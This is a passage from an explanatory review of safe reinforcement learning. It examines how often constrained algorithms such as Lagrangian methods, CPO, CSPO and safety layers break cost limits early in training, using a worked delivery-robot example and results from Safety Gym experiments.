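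Both approaches can have this problem because CPO and the first Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested all work from fresh data. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend methods with a memory or a model. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) tests a simple kind of memory, which stores the actions that got a robot out of danger and reuses them in similar situations. Adding this to a Lagrangian method reduced the number of failures during training in five of six tasks and left it unchanged in the other. In a navigation task, failures fell from 70% to 29% of the number recorded for an algorithm with no cost limit. But the memory is empty at the start, so it can only help after the robot has been in danger and escaped.

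### A multiplier that starts at zero

Lagrangian methods add a further delay because the penalty has to grow. Researchers commonly start the multiplier at zero. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) lists an initial value of 0.0 for its Lagrangian baseline, and *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes zero in its theoretical analysis. Achiam and colleagues also used zero by default for the primal-dual method they compared with CPO. They note that this choice requires no prior knowledge of the environment and makes sense when the first policy is feasible.

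When it isn't, the agent at first learns as if harm didn't matter. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a multiplier of 0, a step size of 1 and 100 episodes per update, and always follows the best policy for the current multiplier. Until the multiplier reaches 20, that policy is to take the short route every time, which exceeds the limit by 0.2 collisions per episode. Each update adds 0.2 to the multiplier, so it takes 100 updates to get to 20. In those 10,000 episodes the robot has

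10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 expected collisions,

whereas the limit allows 1,000.

The excess of 2,000 follows directly from the update rule. The multiplier grows only by adding up past excesses, each multiplied by the step size α. If each update uses N episodes and the agent needs a multiplier of λ* to behave safely, then the expected number of collisions above the limit before the multiplier gets there is at least

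N × λ* / α = 100 × 20 / 1 = 2,000

No policy-learning algorithm can avoid this excess if the multiplier starts at zero and follows the standard update rule, and the agent becomes safe only when the multiplier reaches λ*. An algorithm that improves the policy more slowly only spreads the excess over more episodes.

A larger α reduces the excess, which would be 200 with α = 10. But *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation. The PID update of *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* can also react faster, because part of the penalty depends directly on the latest excess. If that part multiplies the excess by 100, the robot's multiplier reaches 20 after a single batch. The robot would still have 30 expected collisions in that batch, against a limit of 10, because the update responds only after an excess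 occurs. The designer would also have to know that 100 is about the right factor.

The other remedy is to start the multiplier higher. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, a high initial value makes exploration safer but may hold back task performance, while a low one delays the discovery of safe policies. For the delivery robot, starting at 25 would prevent collisions at first. The multiplier would then fall by 0.1 per update, reaching 20 after 50 updates, or 5,000 episodes. During that time the robot would earn 4 per episode instead of the 6 that the best feasible policy earns. Starting at 1,000 would keep it on the long route for 980,000 episodes. To choose a value like 25, the designer needs a rough idea of the right collision penalty, which the algorithm was supposed to learn.

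Real training can follow the same course as the example. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent controlled a simulated power plant that had to meet demand while keeping temperatures within limits. At first the agent followed demand closely but broke the temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it stayed within the limits and met demand only when it could do so safely.

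### When the first policy is over the limit

CPO has no such slow build-up, but its trust region keeps it from leaving an unsafe starting policy at once.

As a simplified trust region, suppose that the delivery robot may change p, its probability of taking the short route, by at most 0.1 per update. It starts at p = 0.8 and collects 100 episodes with each policy. Even if it knows the collision probability exactly and reduces p as fast as it can, it has to pass through five infeasible policies:

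| Batch | p | Expected collisions | Allowed by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | | 90 | 50 |

From the sixth batch, the robot can use p = 1/3, which is feasible. The updates that bring it there correspond to CPO's recovery steps. If the robot could change p by only 0.01 per update, it would need 47 batches, with about 804 expected collisions compared with the 470 allowed. Small steps therefore keep an infeasible policy in use for longer, although they protect a feasible one from bad predictions.

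The result looks much better than the 3,000 collisions in the Lagrangian example, but we can't rank the methods from these two calculations, because the Lagrangian robot would do far better with a larger step size and the trust-region robot would do far worse with a smaller trust region.

A random first policy is infeasible in some tasks but not in others. A delivery robot that picks its route by tossing a coin has 0.15 expected collisions, which is over the limit. A legged robot that can't yet walk may be safe because it never reaches the hazard.

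### Poor estimates and random actions

Both examples use the policy's exact expected cost. In practice the robot has to estimate it, and the number of collisions in a batch of 100 episodes varies by chance. A policy that truly averages 0.13 collisions per episode would have ten or fewer in about 23% of batches, so an unsafe policy would often appear feasible. A Lagrangian method would then leave the multiplier unchanged or lower it, and CPO would allow updates that raise the expected cost even though it is already above the limit.

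A safety critic cannot predict harm until its training data includes some. If the algorithm uses the critic both to guide the policy and to set the multiplier, the critic's errors can distort both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that bias in the critic prevented agents whose only input was camera images from learning any safe policy. The remedy was to adjust the multiplier using the costs that the current policy actually incurred, with a sufficiently low learning rate. This keeps the critic's bias out of the multiplier, but the multiplier still responds only after the costs have occurred.

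Exploration adds its own risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* names two common exploration rules that don't account for danger. With ε-greedy exploration, the agent replaces its preferred action with a random one a fraction ε of the time. An R-max agent treats untried actions as if they were very good, so it seeks out all of them, including dangerous ones.

Random actions can push a policy over its limit even after the agent has learned what it needs to know. If the delivery robot aims for p = 1/3 but picks a route at random on a fraction ε of its trips, its actual probability of taking the short route is

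(1 − ε)/3 + ε/2 = 1/3 + ε/6

With ε = 0.1, the policy has 0.105 expected collisions, slightly above the limit. At the start of training, when designers often set ε at or near 1, it has about 0.15. Designers can correct for this by applying the limit to the policy including its random actions, as methods that measure the cost of the policy in use already do.

### New skills bring new danger

The unsafe early phase can begin well into a run. In the Ant-Circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that their primal-dual method roughly kept to the cost limit until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and its cost rose sharply. Each iteration used at least 50,000 steps, so this happened after at least 17.5 million steps.

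Before then, the robot was safe largely because it was slow. A method that raises the multiplier only in response to costs does not raise it in such a period, and lowers it if it started high. Achiam and colleagues use the spike to argue against a high starting value as a general solution. Once the multiplier has fallen, the agent can learn a new behaviour that needs a higher one, and the value needed may rise faster than the method can increase the multiplier.

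The initial protection can wear off completely before it is needed. Suppose the delivery robot's multiplier starts at 25, but a locked gate keeps the robot off the short route for the first 250 updates. The robot has no collisions in that time, so the multiplier falls by 0.1 at each update and reaches 0 just as the robot learns to open the gate. The robot then has all 3,000 collisions, as it would have if the multiplier had started at 0.

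CPO carries no multiplier over from a slow period, and it had no such spike with the ant.

Anyone who watches a robot only in its first hours of training could therefore miss the most dangerous part. A clean record from when the robot can barely move doesn't show that it will be safe once it can run, so the 3,000 clean trials would have to come after it has learned to run.

### Loosening the limit on purpose

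Some researchers accept more harm early in training in exchange for a better final policy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that a strict safety limit from the start hampers exploration and can trap the agent in a poor solution. For example, a robot crossing a space with obstacles may settle on a long detour and never try another route if it tries to avoid collisions from the start, but if it ignores them at first, it may find the direct route and then learn to avoid the obstacles along it.

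Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, keeps CPO's update but adds two terms to the predicted cost, one of which stayed close to zero in practice. The other gives a candidate policy extra credit for avoiding states in which the agent has already overspent its cost budget. For each such state, the credit depends on

[α / (1 − α)] × (1 − β) × (expected future cost from that state)

Here β is 1 while the agent is within its budget and falls towards 0 as it overspends, and α is a factor that falls over the course of training. Take a state with an expected future cost of 10, reached after the agent has spent twice its limit, so that β is about 0.24. With α = 0.9 the extra credit is about 69, with α = 0.5 it is 7.6, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.8. Early in training, a policy that avoids a few very bad states can therefore earn enough credit to take many risks elsewhere and still pass the check. (If a policy makes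 those states more likely, the same term counts against it.)

Xu and colleagues write that α falls to 0, which would restore the original constraint. But under their formula, α can't fall below a value set by a constant the designer chooses, so the extra budget vanishes completely only if that constant is tiny or the agent stops exceeding its budget. In their experiments, α did end up close to 0.

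Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four simulated tasks. In one, a drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. At first, its reward and cost were both high, close to those of TRPO, which has no cost limit. The cost then gradually fell to the limit. Across the tasks, ESB-CPO earned more reward than most of the other constrained methods, and its final costs were within the limit or very close to it. When they removed the extra credit, the agent earned much less reward but had slightly lower costs.

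In another task, the limit was so high that it hardly restricted the agent. ESB-CPO eventually did about as well as TRPO, but some of the other constrained methods did much worse. This supports the claim that constrained methods can hold back learning even when the limit is loose, although other weaknesses in those methods could also explain the result. The experiments don't show whether a strict method would have found the same policies with more training or with better exploration inside the limit.

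Zhang and Guo made a similar trade-off when they started with a looser limit and tightened it. In both cases, the designer gives up protection early in training, when the agent knows least. That is reasonable in a simulator. If people were near the robot, the designer would have to explain to them why its limit is looser before it has learned to avoid them.

### When the early phase is safe, or harmless

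Training does not always begin with a burst of harm. If the first policy is well within the limit, small updates can keep later policies within it or close to it. Suppose the delivery robot starts at p = 0.1, with 0.03 expected collisions, and can change p by at most 0.1 per update. Even if it badly underestimates the danger of the short route, it moves to 0.2 and then 0.3, both of which are feasible. The first infeasible policy it can reach is p = 0.4, and by then it has made about 60 trips on the short route and had about 18 collisions to learn from. That policy has 0.12 expected collisions, a fifth over the limit, whereas the robot that started at p = 0.8 had 2.4 times the permitted collisions in its first batch. A safe start is a form of prior knowledge, though the designer may not have to supply it in tasks where an untrained agent does very little.

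Harm is also easier to avoid when there is some warning of it. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, the cost rose gradually as the robot came closer to failure, for instance to hitting an obstacle, so the robot could learn from a near miss that it was in danger, without having to crash. A cost that stays at zero until the crash gives no such warning.

A designer may also have meant the limit to apply to training as a whole. If an unsafe step means a scratched bumper, a bad first week followed by a careful year may be acceptable, and the average over the run is the right measure. This reasoning doesn't work for injuries because, as Plaut and colleagues put it, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

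Most research avoids the question by training in simulation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that unacceptable outcomes don't exist there, since at worst someone has to restart the program. If the agent stops learning before it leaves the simulator, and the simulator contains the hazards it will meet outside, only the final policy matters for safety. In that case, a method like ESB-CPO that breaks its limit early but ends with a good feasible policy is preferable to one that is cautious throughout and ends with a poor policy.

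Both conditions can fail. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet real-world situations that their training didn't cover. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* concludes that an agent on a real task has to learn about unsafe states without visiting them. A delivery robot trained in a simulator without cyclists may have completed millions of episodes without a safety violation, but it can't have learned from them how to pass a cyclist safely. If it has no other relevant knowledge, it is in the same position as the robot choosing between A and B.

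## What have experiments recorded about violations during training?

Almost all records of harm during training come from simulated robots. Some researchers count unsafe steps, others count unsafe episodes or time how long each violation lasts, and many evaluate only the final policy. These measures can give different results, so a claim that a method is safe depends on the measure used.

### Final cost and average cost in Safety Gym

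When Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019, they compared five algorithms on 18 tasks. In each task, one of three robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, and the layout changed randomly each episode. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Training lasted 10 million steps for the two simpler robots, Point and Car, and 100 million for the four-legged Doggo, with three runs per task.

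Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, take no account of cost. Two others add a Lagrange multiplier to them, and the fifth is CPO. The scores below are averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO:

| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
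| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The violation score is the amount by which a method's final cost exceeds the limit of 25, divided by PPO's excess. If PPO ended with 75 unsafe steps per episode, a score of 0.593 would mean about 55 unsafe steps and a score of 0.026 about 26. The Lagrangian methods therefore ended close to the limit, unlike CPO, but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return.

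The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5% of PPO's return, so they kept to the limit without doing the task. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return but ended slightly further over the limit than PPO, which ignores costs. Unlike the simulated ant that was harmless until it learned to run, Doggo can reach a hazard before it has learned anything, because Ray and colleagues designed it so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around.

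A final violation near zero is no evidence of a safe start. Suppose a robot averages 60 unsafe steps per episode over its first million steps and exactly 25 from then on. Its final violation is zero, although it took 35,000 more unsafe steps than the limit allows. The cost rate includes those steps, but later steps dilute them, as they did the delivery robot's reckless start:

| Training steps so far | Current cost per episode | Cost rate so far |
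|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 0.060 |
| 2 million | 25 | 0.0425 |
| 5 million | 25 | 0.032 |
| 10 million | 25 | 0.0285 |

By the end, the cost rate is only 14% above the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit. Ray and colleagues plot both quantities against training time. The cost-rate curve is harder to read because it stays above 0.025 long after the robot has come within its limit.

The relative cost rates in the first table also don't show whether a method met the limit on average. A quarter of PPO's rate would be 25 unsafe steps per episode on a task where PPO averaged 100 over all of training, but 50 on a task where it averaged 200.

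### When the violations happen

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted the episodes that broke the limit at two points in training, which shows roughly when the harm occurred. In one task, the simulated runner HalfCheetah had to stay below half the speed of an agent trained without a limit. In the other, Car-Racing, a car steered by camera images was never supposed to skid. Each episode had 1,000 steps. They compared their own algorithm, CAP, with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another constrained method.

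| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, first 100 episodes | HalfCheetah, 1,000 episodes | Car-Racing, first 200 episodes | Car-Racing, 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 378 | 196 | 975 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 108 | 101.3 | 101.3 |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 202.8 | 172 | 581 |
| CAP | 1.7 | not run | 93.3 | not run |

On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in about half of its first 200 episodes and in none of the next 800. Its final cost was zero, so it would look perfectly safe if only final policies were compared. However, its final return was lower than that of a car acting at random. FOCOPS learned to drive, but it skidded in 86% of its first 200 episodes and in about half of the rest.

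In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the violations came later in training. None of the three baselines broke the speed limit in the first 100 episodes, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the robot not yet having learned to run. PPO-Lagrangian then broke it in 108 of the remaining 900 episodes.

Over the same 100 episodes, CAP had 1.7 violating episodes and the baselines had none, but CAP had learned to run by then, with a return of about 1,456. PPO-Lagrangian needed 1,000 episodes and 108 violations to reach about 1,437. Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps can favour one that has learned nothing, so it helps to compare them at equal skill as well. CAP's advantage was much smaller on Car-Racing, where it learned to drive but still skidded in nearly half of its episodes.

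CAP plans actions using a learned model of the environment. Because the model may be wrong, CAP adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the prediction is uncertain. A factor κ scales this penalty. Like a Lagrange multiplier, κ rises when the real cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it scales a penalty for entering unfamiliar situations, even those where the robot has never been harmed.

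For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps every policy in training within the limit, with high probability. The penalty for an action depends on n, the number of times the agent has tried it in that state:

u = √[ (S / 8n) × ln(4KSA / δ) ]

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of episodes, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. On an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, 30 episodes and δ = 0.05, u drops to 0.1 only after about 10,700 visits to each of the 256 state-action pairs. Ma and colleagues used 15,000 steps in total in their own experiment on an 8 × 8 grid. They acknowledge that the penalty in the proof can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint, and they replace it with κ/√n. When κ was adjusted automatically, CAP computed no unsafe policy in any of 100 simulated grids, whereas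 versions with a fixed κ did. The guarantee doesn't cover this practical version, and the algorithm still gathers its first data with a random policy.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) reports how long the early phase lasted. In its experiments, the Point robot trained for 5 million steps on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, with five runs per algorithm. CPO and LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, took roughly 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes, or 30% of the training run) to come within the limit of 25.

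The paper's own algorithm, CERL, was the only one that stayed within the limit throughout training. It trains several models of the environment and evaluates each policy with the model that predicts the highest cost. It also uses a barrier that grows as this predicted cost approaches the limit. LAMBDA did slightly better on one task at the end of training, so CERL may have given up some reward for safety.

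As and colleagues don't claim that CERL is certain to be safe. The guarantee for its optimiser requires a safe starting policy and other conditions that are hard to check in practice. They also estimated each policy's cost from ten episodes, which is enough to detect a policy that regularly exceeds the limit but could easily miss a rare accident.

### Correcting an action before the robot takes it

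A different way to reduce early violations is to leave the learning algorithm alone and correct its actions. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, did this with a safety layer, a short calculation between the policy and the robot. The layer uses a measurable quantity such as a temperature or a position, which must stay below a limit C. A small neural network, trained beforehand, predicts how the next value depends on the action:

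next value ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the present value, a is the action and g is the network's estimate of how strongly the action affects the value. If the prediction is above C, the layer replaces the action with the closest one that brings it down to C:

a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g))

Suppose a ball on a line is at 0.85 and must stay below 0.9. Each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1, and the policy chooses a velocity of 1, which would take it to 0.95. Then the multiplier λ is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9. λ is computed for this one action, so it doesn't have to build up over many episodes.

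Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target without leaving a line or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They compared three versions of the learning algorithm DDPG: one without protection, one with reward shaping and one with the safety layer. The shaping penalty applied within a certain distance of the boundary. They tried six distances for each task and kept the best.

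With the safety layer, none of the ten runs on any task had a violation. With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance tested, and no distance worked best across the tasks. On the spaceship tasks, shaping made the returns strongly negative. The safety layer also helped the agent learn by preventing violations, which ended the episode and left the agent less time to find the target.

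Dalal and colleagues recorded zero violations, but they counted only those in a separate test episode after each training episode. Ray and colleagues recommend counting everything the agent does, since an agent may act more cautiously in a test than while it explores. The count also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that trained the layer's network, any of which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues expect that in a real system a conservative backup controller would take over before the system reached a limit, which would itself leave some slack, so collecting such data need not cause damage.

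When Dalal and colleagues trained the network on data from episodes that each repeated a single random action, instead of changing the action at each step, its predictions became more accurate but the layer protected the robot less well. Presumably the network had seen fewer of the actions that an exploring agent might try.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it works best when the robot can still avoid harm at the last moment. Dalal and colleagues left a margin inside each boundary so that the spaceship had time to slow down. A car travelling too fast to stop would need a much larger margin or a longer prediction. An extension to several agents, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021), does not guarantee zero violations, although they were very rare in its simulations.

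### Long violations and short ones

The cost rate treats fifty separate slips the same as one accident that lasts fifty steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations are usually more dangerous, and they also think that an agent learns less from them, because it spends its time deep inside a hazard instead of finding out where the edge is. They propose a measure called EMCC, for expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which they calculate as follows:

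- For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
- Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes.
- Average over the batches in each third of training.

Suppose a 50-step episode contains eight unsafe steps. It scores 8/50 = 0.16 if those steps are consecutive, but 2/50 = 0.04 if they come in four separate pairs.

Eckel and colleagues tested the measure partly on Circle2D, a task in which an agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best safe route leads round the edge and into a corridor on the far side. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. At the hardest level, three of the five algorithms scored as follows:

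| Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.3 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.0 |

WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. It has the same cost rate as CPO and ends with an almost perfectly safe policy, but its EMCC of 0.50 in the last third corresponds to 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode, compared with 10 for CPO. Neither the cost rate nor the final cost shows these long stays in the forbidden region.

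EMCC can mislead too. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest values in the table because it learned to ignore the limit and walk straight across the forbidden region. The crossing takes nine steps, which gives an EMCC of 9/50 = 0.18 in every episode. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. An agent that spent half its time in danger would have an even lower EMCC if its unsafe steps alternated with safe ones.

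The number of episodes per batch also affects comparisons between the algorithms. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected at least ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC collected only one. The largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so CPO's advantage over WCSAC is probably greater than the table suggests.

Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which learn only from fresh data, do their most dangerous exploration early in training. Their numbers mostly support this. Between the first and last thirds of training, EMCC fell clearly on five of the seven tasks and changed little or rose somewhat on the other two. On a task that set a speed limit for a one-legged robot, CPO's EMCC fell from 0.79 to 0.18.

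Algorithms that reuse stored experience showed no such pattern. On the same speed task, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC rose from 0.61 to 0.97, and its final policy took about 265 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues had recommended methods with a memory, but this result suggests that memory isn't enough if the algorithm fails to enforce the limit.

The speed task also shows how a cost curve can make early training look safer than it is. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a related method that uses a barrier. But its episodes were much shorter, so there was less time to accumulate cost. EMCC, which divides by episode length, was higher for TRPO-Lagrangian (0.85) than for SAC-LB (0.76). Some of that gap may come from the difference in batch size.

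### Faster recovery and more caution about rare actions

Work from 2026 still treats slow correction as a problem for Lagrangian methods. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a second penalty that takes effect as soon as the policy exceeds its limit. The total price on cost becomes

λ + αw × (excess cost), where w ≈ 1 / (slope of the cost)²

The slope measures how quickly the cost changes as the policy's parameters change. When it is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot, so CSPO adds a smaller extra term. For example, with α = 0.85 and an excess of 10, the term is about 2.1 if the slope is 2 and about 0.34 if it is 5. The term disappears once the policy is within its limit. It resembles the proportional part of a PID controller, except that its strength adapts to the slope.

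Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. They measured how many epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) a policy needed to return to its limit after exceeding it. CSPO took the following number of epochs on average:

| Task | Where the cost slope was shallow | Where it was steep |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.6 | 5.3 |
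| Humanoid | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.2 | 7.5 |

In the reported experiments, CSPO generally recovered quickly compared with the other methods, though it wasn't the fastest in every case. It recovers more slowly on steep slopes by design, because it makes smaller corrections there to preserve reward.

However, the CSPO experiments count violations only after the first 30% of training. An algorithm that exceeded the limit in every epoch up to that point and never again would have a violation frequency of zero. In the experiments of As and colleagues, CPO and LAMBDA took about this long to become safe, so this count could miss their whole early phase. CSPO's results are good evidence that it recovers quickly later in training, but they don't show how much harm it does at the start. Its extra penalty also has no effect until the first violation.

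*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with early training, when an agent inevitably visits states it knows little about. Before each update, SHAPO makes a small change to the policy that lowers its expected score. It then computes a correction that would improve this worse policy and applies that correction to the original one. In a simplified case, this gives more weight to rare actions that turned out badly and less to rare actions that turned out well.

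The size of the effect depends on how unusual the action is. Mani and colleagues analyse a policy whose actions follow a bell curve. With the size of the change set to 0.1, an action one standard deviation from the average keeps almost the same weight whether it was harmful or beneficial. An action three standard deviations away counts for about 30% more if it was harmful and about 24% less if it was beneficial, so a single rare accident influences the policy more than a single rare success.

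Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing algorithms, including CPO and a PID Lagrangian method. They tested the combinations on two Safety Gym tasks and two tasks in which a simulated robot had to run without falling. Over five runs per task, SHAPO improved safety, reward or both. The safety scores were the cost rate and the total number of falls, which include the early phase but don't show how much of the harm occurred then. SHAPO also made episodes with very high costs less common. On the harder running task, though, falls remained fairly frequent, as the 95th percentile of cost stayed near one fall per episode.

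SHAPO's standard setting may not provide the most caution early in training, when it is needed most. Mani and colleagues interpret the size of SHAPO's change as a level of pessimism, which depends on how much data the agent has. If the size stays constant, pessimism is lowest at the start and rises as data accumulate. They also tried keeping pessimism constant, which makes the changes larger early on, and both versions did better than the original algorithm.

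### Conflicting results on CPO

The 2019 Safety Gym results contradict the original CPO experiments. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO stayed close to its limit while a primal-dual method often overshot. Ray and colleagues later found that Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit and that CPO exceeded it on nearly every task. Achiam was the lead author of the first study and a co-author of the second, so rivalry can't explain the difference.

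Ray and colleagues infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder, so errors in CPO's approximations matter more. They also left out the cost shaping used in the original experiments, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since CPO had stayed near its limit without cost shaping in 2017. Tuning could also have contributed, because they adjusted the settings by hand and warn that their results don't show the best each algorithm can do.

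Later experiments give a mixed picture. Eckel and colleagues found that on a task where the Point robot circles within boundaries, CPO ended with 13 unsafe steps per episode and TRPO-Lagrangian with 75. On a task where it steers between hazards, CPO had 43 and TRPO-Lagrangian 27. Both tasks had a limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues report these final costs for four tasks in which a robot navigates around hazards, again with a limit of 25:

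| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 23.4 |

CPO was at or above the limit on all four tasks, but on three the excess was less than 3 unsafe steps. On two tasks with a speed limit, Ant and Humanoid, it ended well below 25. CPO seems to have trouble staying within the limit mainly when its cost is hard to predict, such as among randomly placed hazards. The size of the excess depends heavily on the task and the implementation.

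With only three or five runs, an average can also suggest behaviour that no run showed. On one level of Circle2D, WCSAC had an average final cost of 3.5, which is within the limit of 5. But Eckel and colleagues explain that some of its runs ignored the forbidden region while the others avoided it completely. If two of the three runs had a cost of zero, the third must have had a cost of about 10, twice the limit.

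Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a new algorithm and had more reason to tune it than to tune its competitors. Mani and colleagues kept the settings of the existing algorithms fixed and tuned only what SHAPO added. Belouadah and colleagues used one value of α for running tasks and another for navigation, though they also propose a formula that sets α automatically. Ray and colleagues and Eckel and colleagues were not promoting their own algorithms, so their evidence of violations during training is more convincing than another report of a new method outperforming its competitors.

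Researchers also chose the limits on unsafe steps for the benchmark. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 per episode for every task, while Mani and colleagues used 10 on two of the same tasks. A robot that averages 20 unsafe steps per episode is within the first limit but at twice the second. In Safety Gym, many of those steps consist of driving over a marked circle on the ground, and the episode then continues. If the circle stood for a person, the first of those steps would matter far more than the average number per episode.

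## What must be known beforehand for learning to be safe from the first step?

Learning can be safe from the first step only if the designer supplies some knowledge in advance, because an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which first action is safe. This knowledge can be a policy that already satisfies the safety constraints, a model of the environment with known error bounds, a rule that identifies dangerous actions, or data from earlier operation. Most algorithms need more than one of these, and their guarantees hold only if the knowledge is correct.

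### A safe baseline policy

The delivery robot's obvious baseline policy is to take the long route on every trip. This policy causes no collisions but earns only 4 per trip, whereas the best feasible policy earns 6. The robot has to get from the baseline to the best policy without ever exceeding 0.1 expected collisions per trip.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost return is below the limit. It also needs that policy's cost return, though the paper shows how to relax this requirement. It doesn't need the rewards, costs or transition probabilities in advance.

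The algorithm estimates reward and cost from experience, then raises both estimates by margins that shrink as the agent gathers data. This makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, especially for actions it has rarely tried. In each episode, the agent first uses the raised costs to calculate the baseline's cost return. If the result is at least halfway from the baseline's true cost return to the limit, the agent runs the baseline. Otherwise it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest return under the raised rewards, among those whose cost return under the raised costs is within the limit, and runs that policy.

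The margin added to the cost of an action is

(1 + HS) × √(Z / N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK / δ)

N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, K is the number of episodes and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs is feasible.

For the delivery robot, H and S are 1 and A is 2. Suppose it will make 1 million trips and δ is 0.05. It then needs about 32,000 trips on the long route before the raised cost of that route falls to 0.05, halfway to the limit. Only then does it try the short route, and at first very rarely. If 30% of its short trips end in a collision, it progresses roughly as follows:

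| Short trips so far | Total trips so far | Raised estimate of collisions per short trip | Largest p allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 9.0 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 36,000 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 48,000 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 103,000 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The formula has no cap, so it can give an impossible estimate of 9 collisions per trip. After 103,000 trips, the cautious robot has had about 3,000 collisions, as many as the robot whose Lagrange multiplier started at zero had in its first 10,000 trips. The cautious robot is well within its limit of 10,300 collisions for that period, but it has earned only about three quarters of what the best feasible policy would have.

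Liu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in return grows roughly as √K, so running four times as many episodes doubles the total and halves the average per episode. The bound is also inversely proportional to the gap between the baseline's cost return and the limit. If the robot's baseline were p = 0.3, with 0.09 expected collisions, the robot would need more than 6 million trips to pass the halfway test, so it would spend the whole run on the baseline. A cautious baseline is therefore more useful to this algorithm than one with a higher return that is close to the limit.

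The guarantee covers the expected cost of each policy, not the cost of each trip, so the robot can have 3,000 collisions without violating it. The algorithm also can't be used with a limit of zero, because no policy has a cost return below zero.

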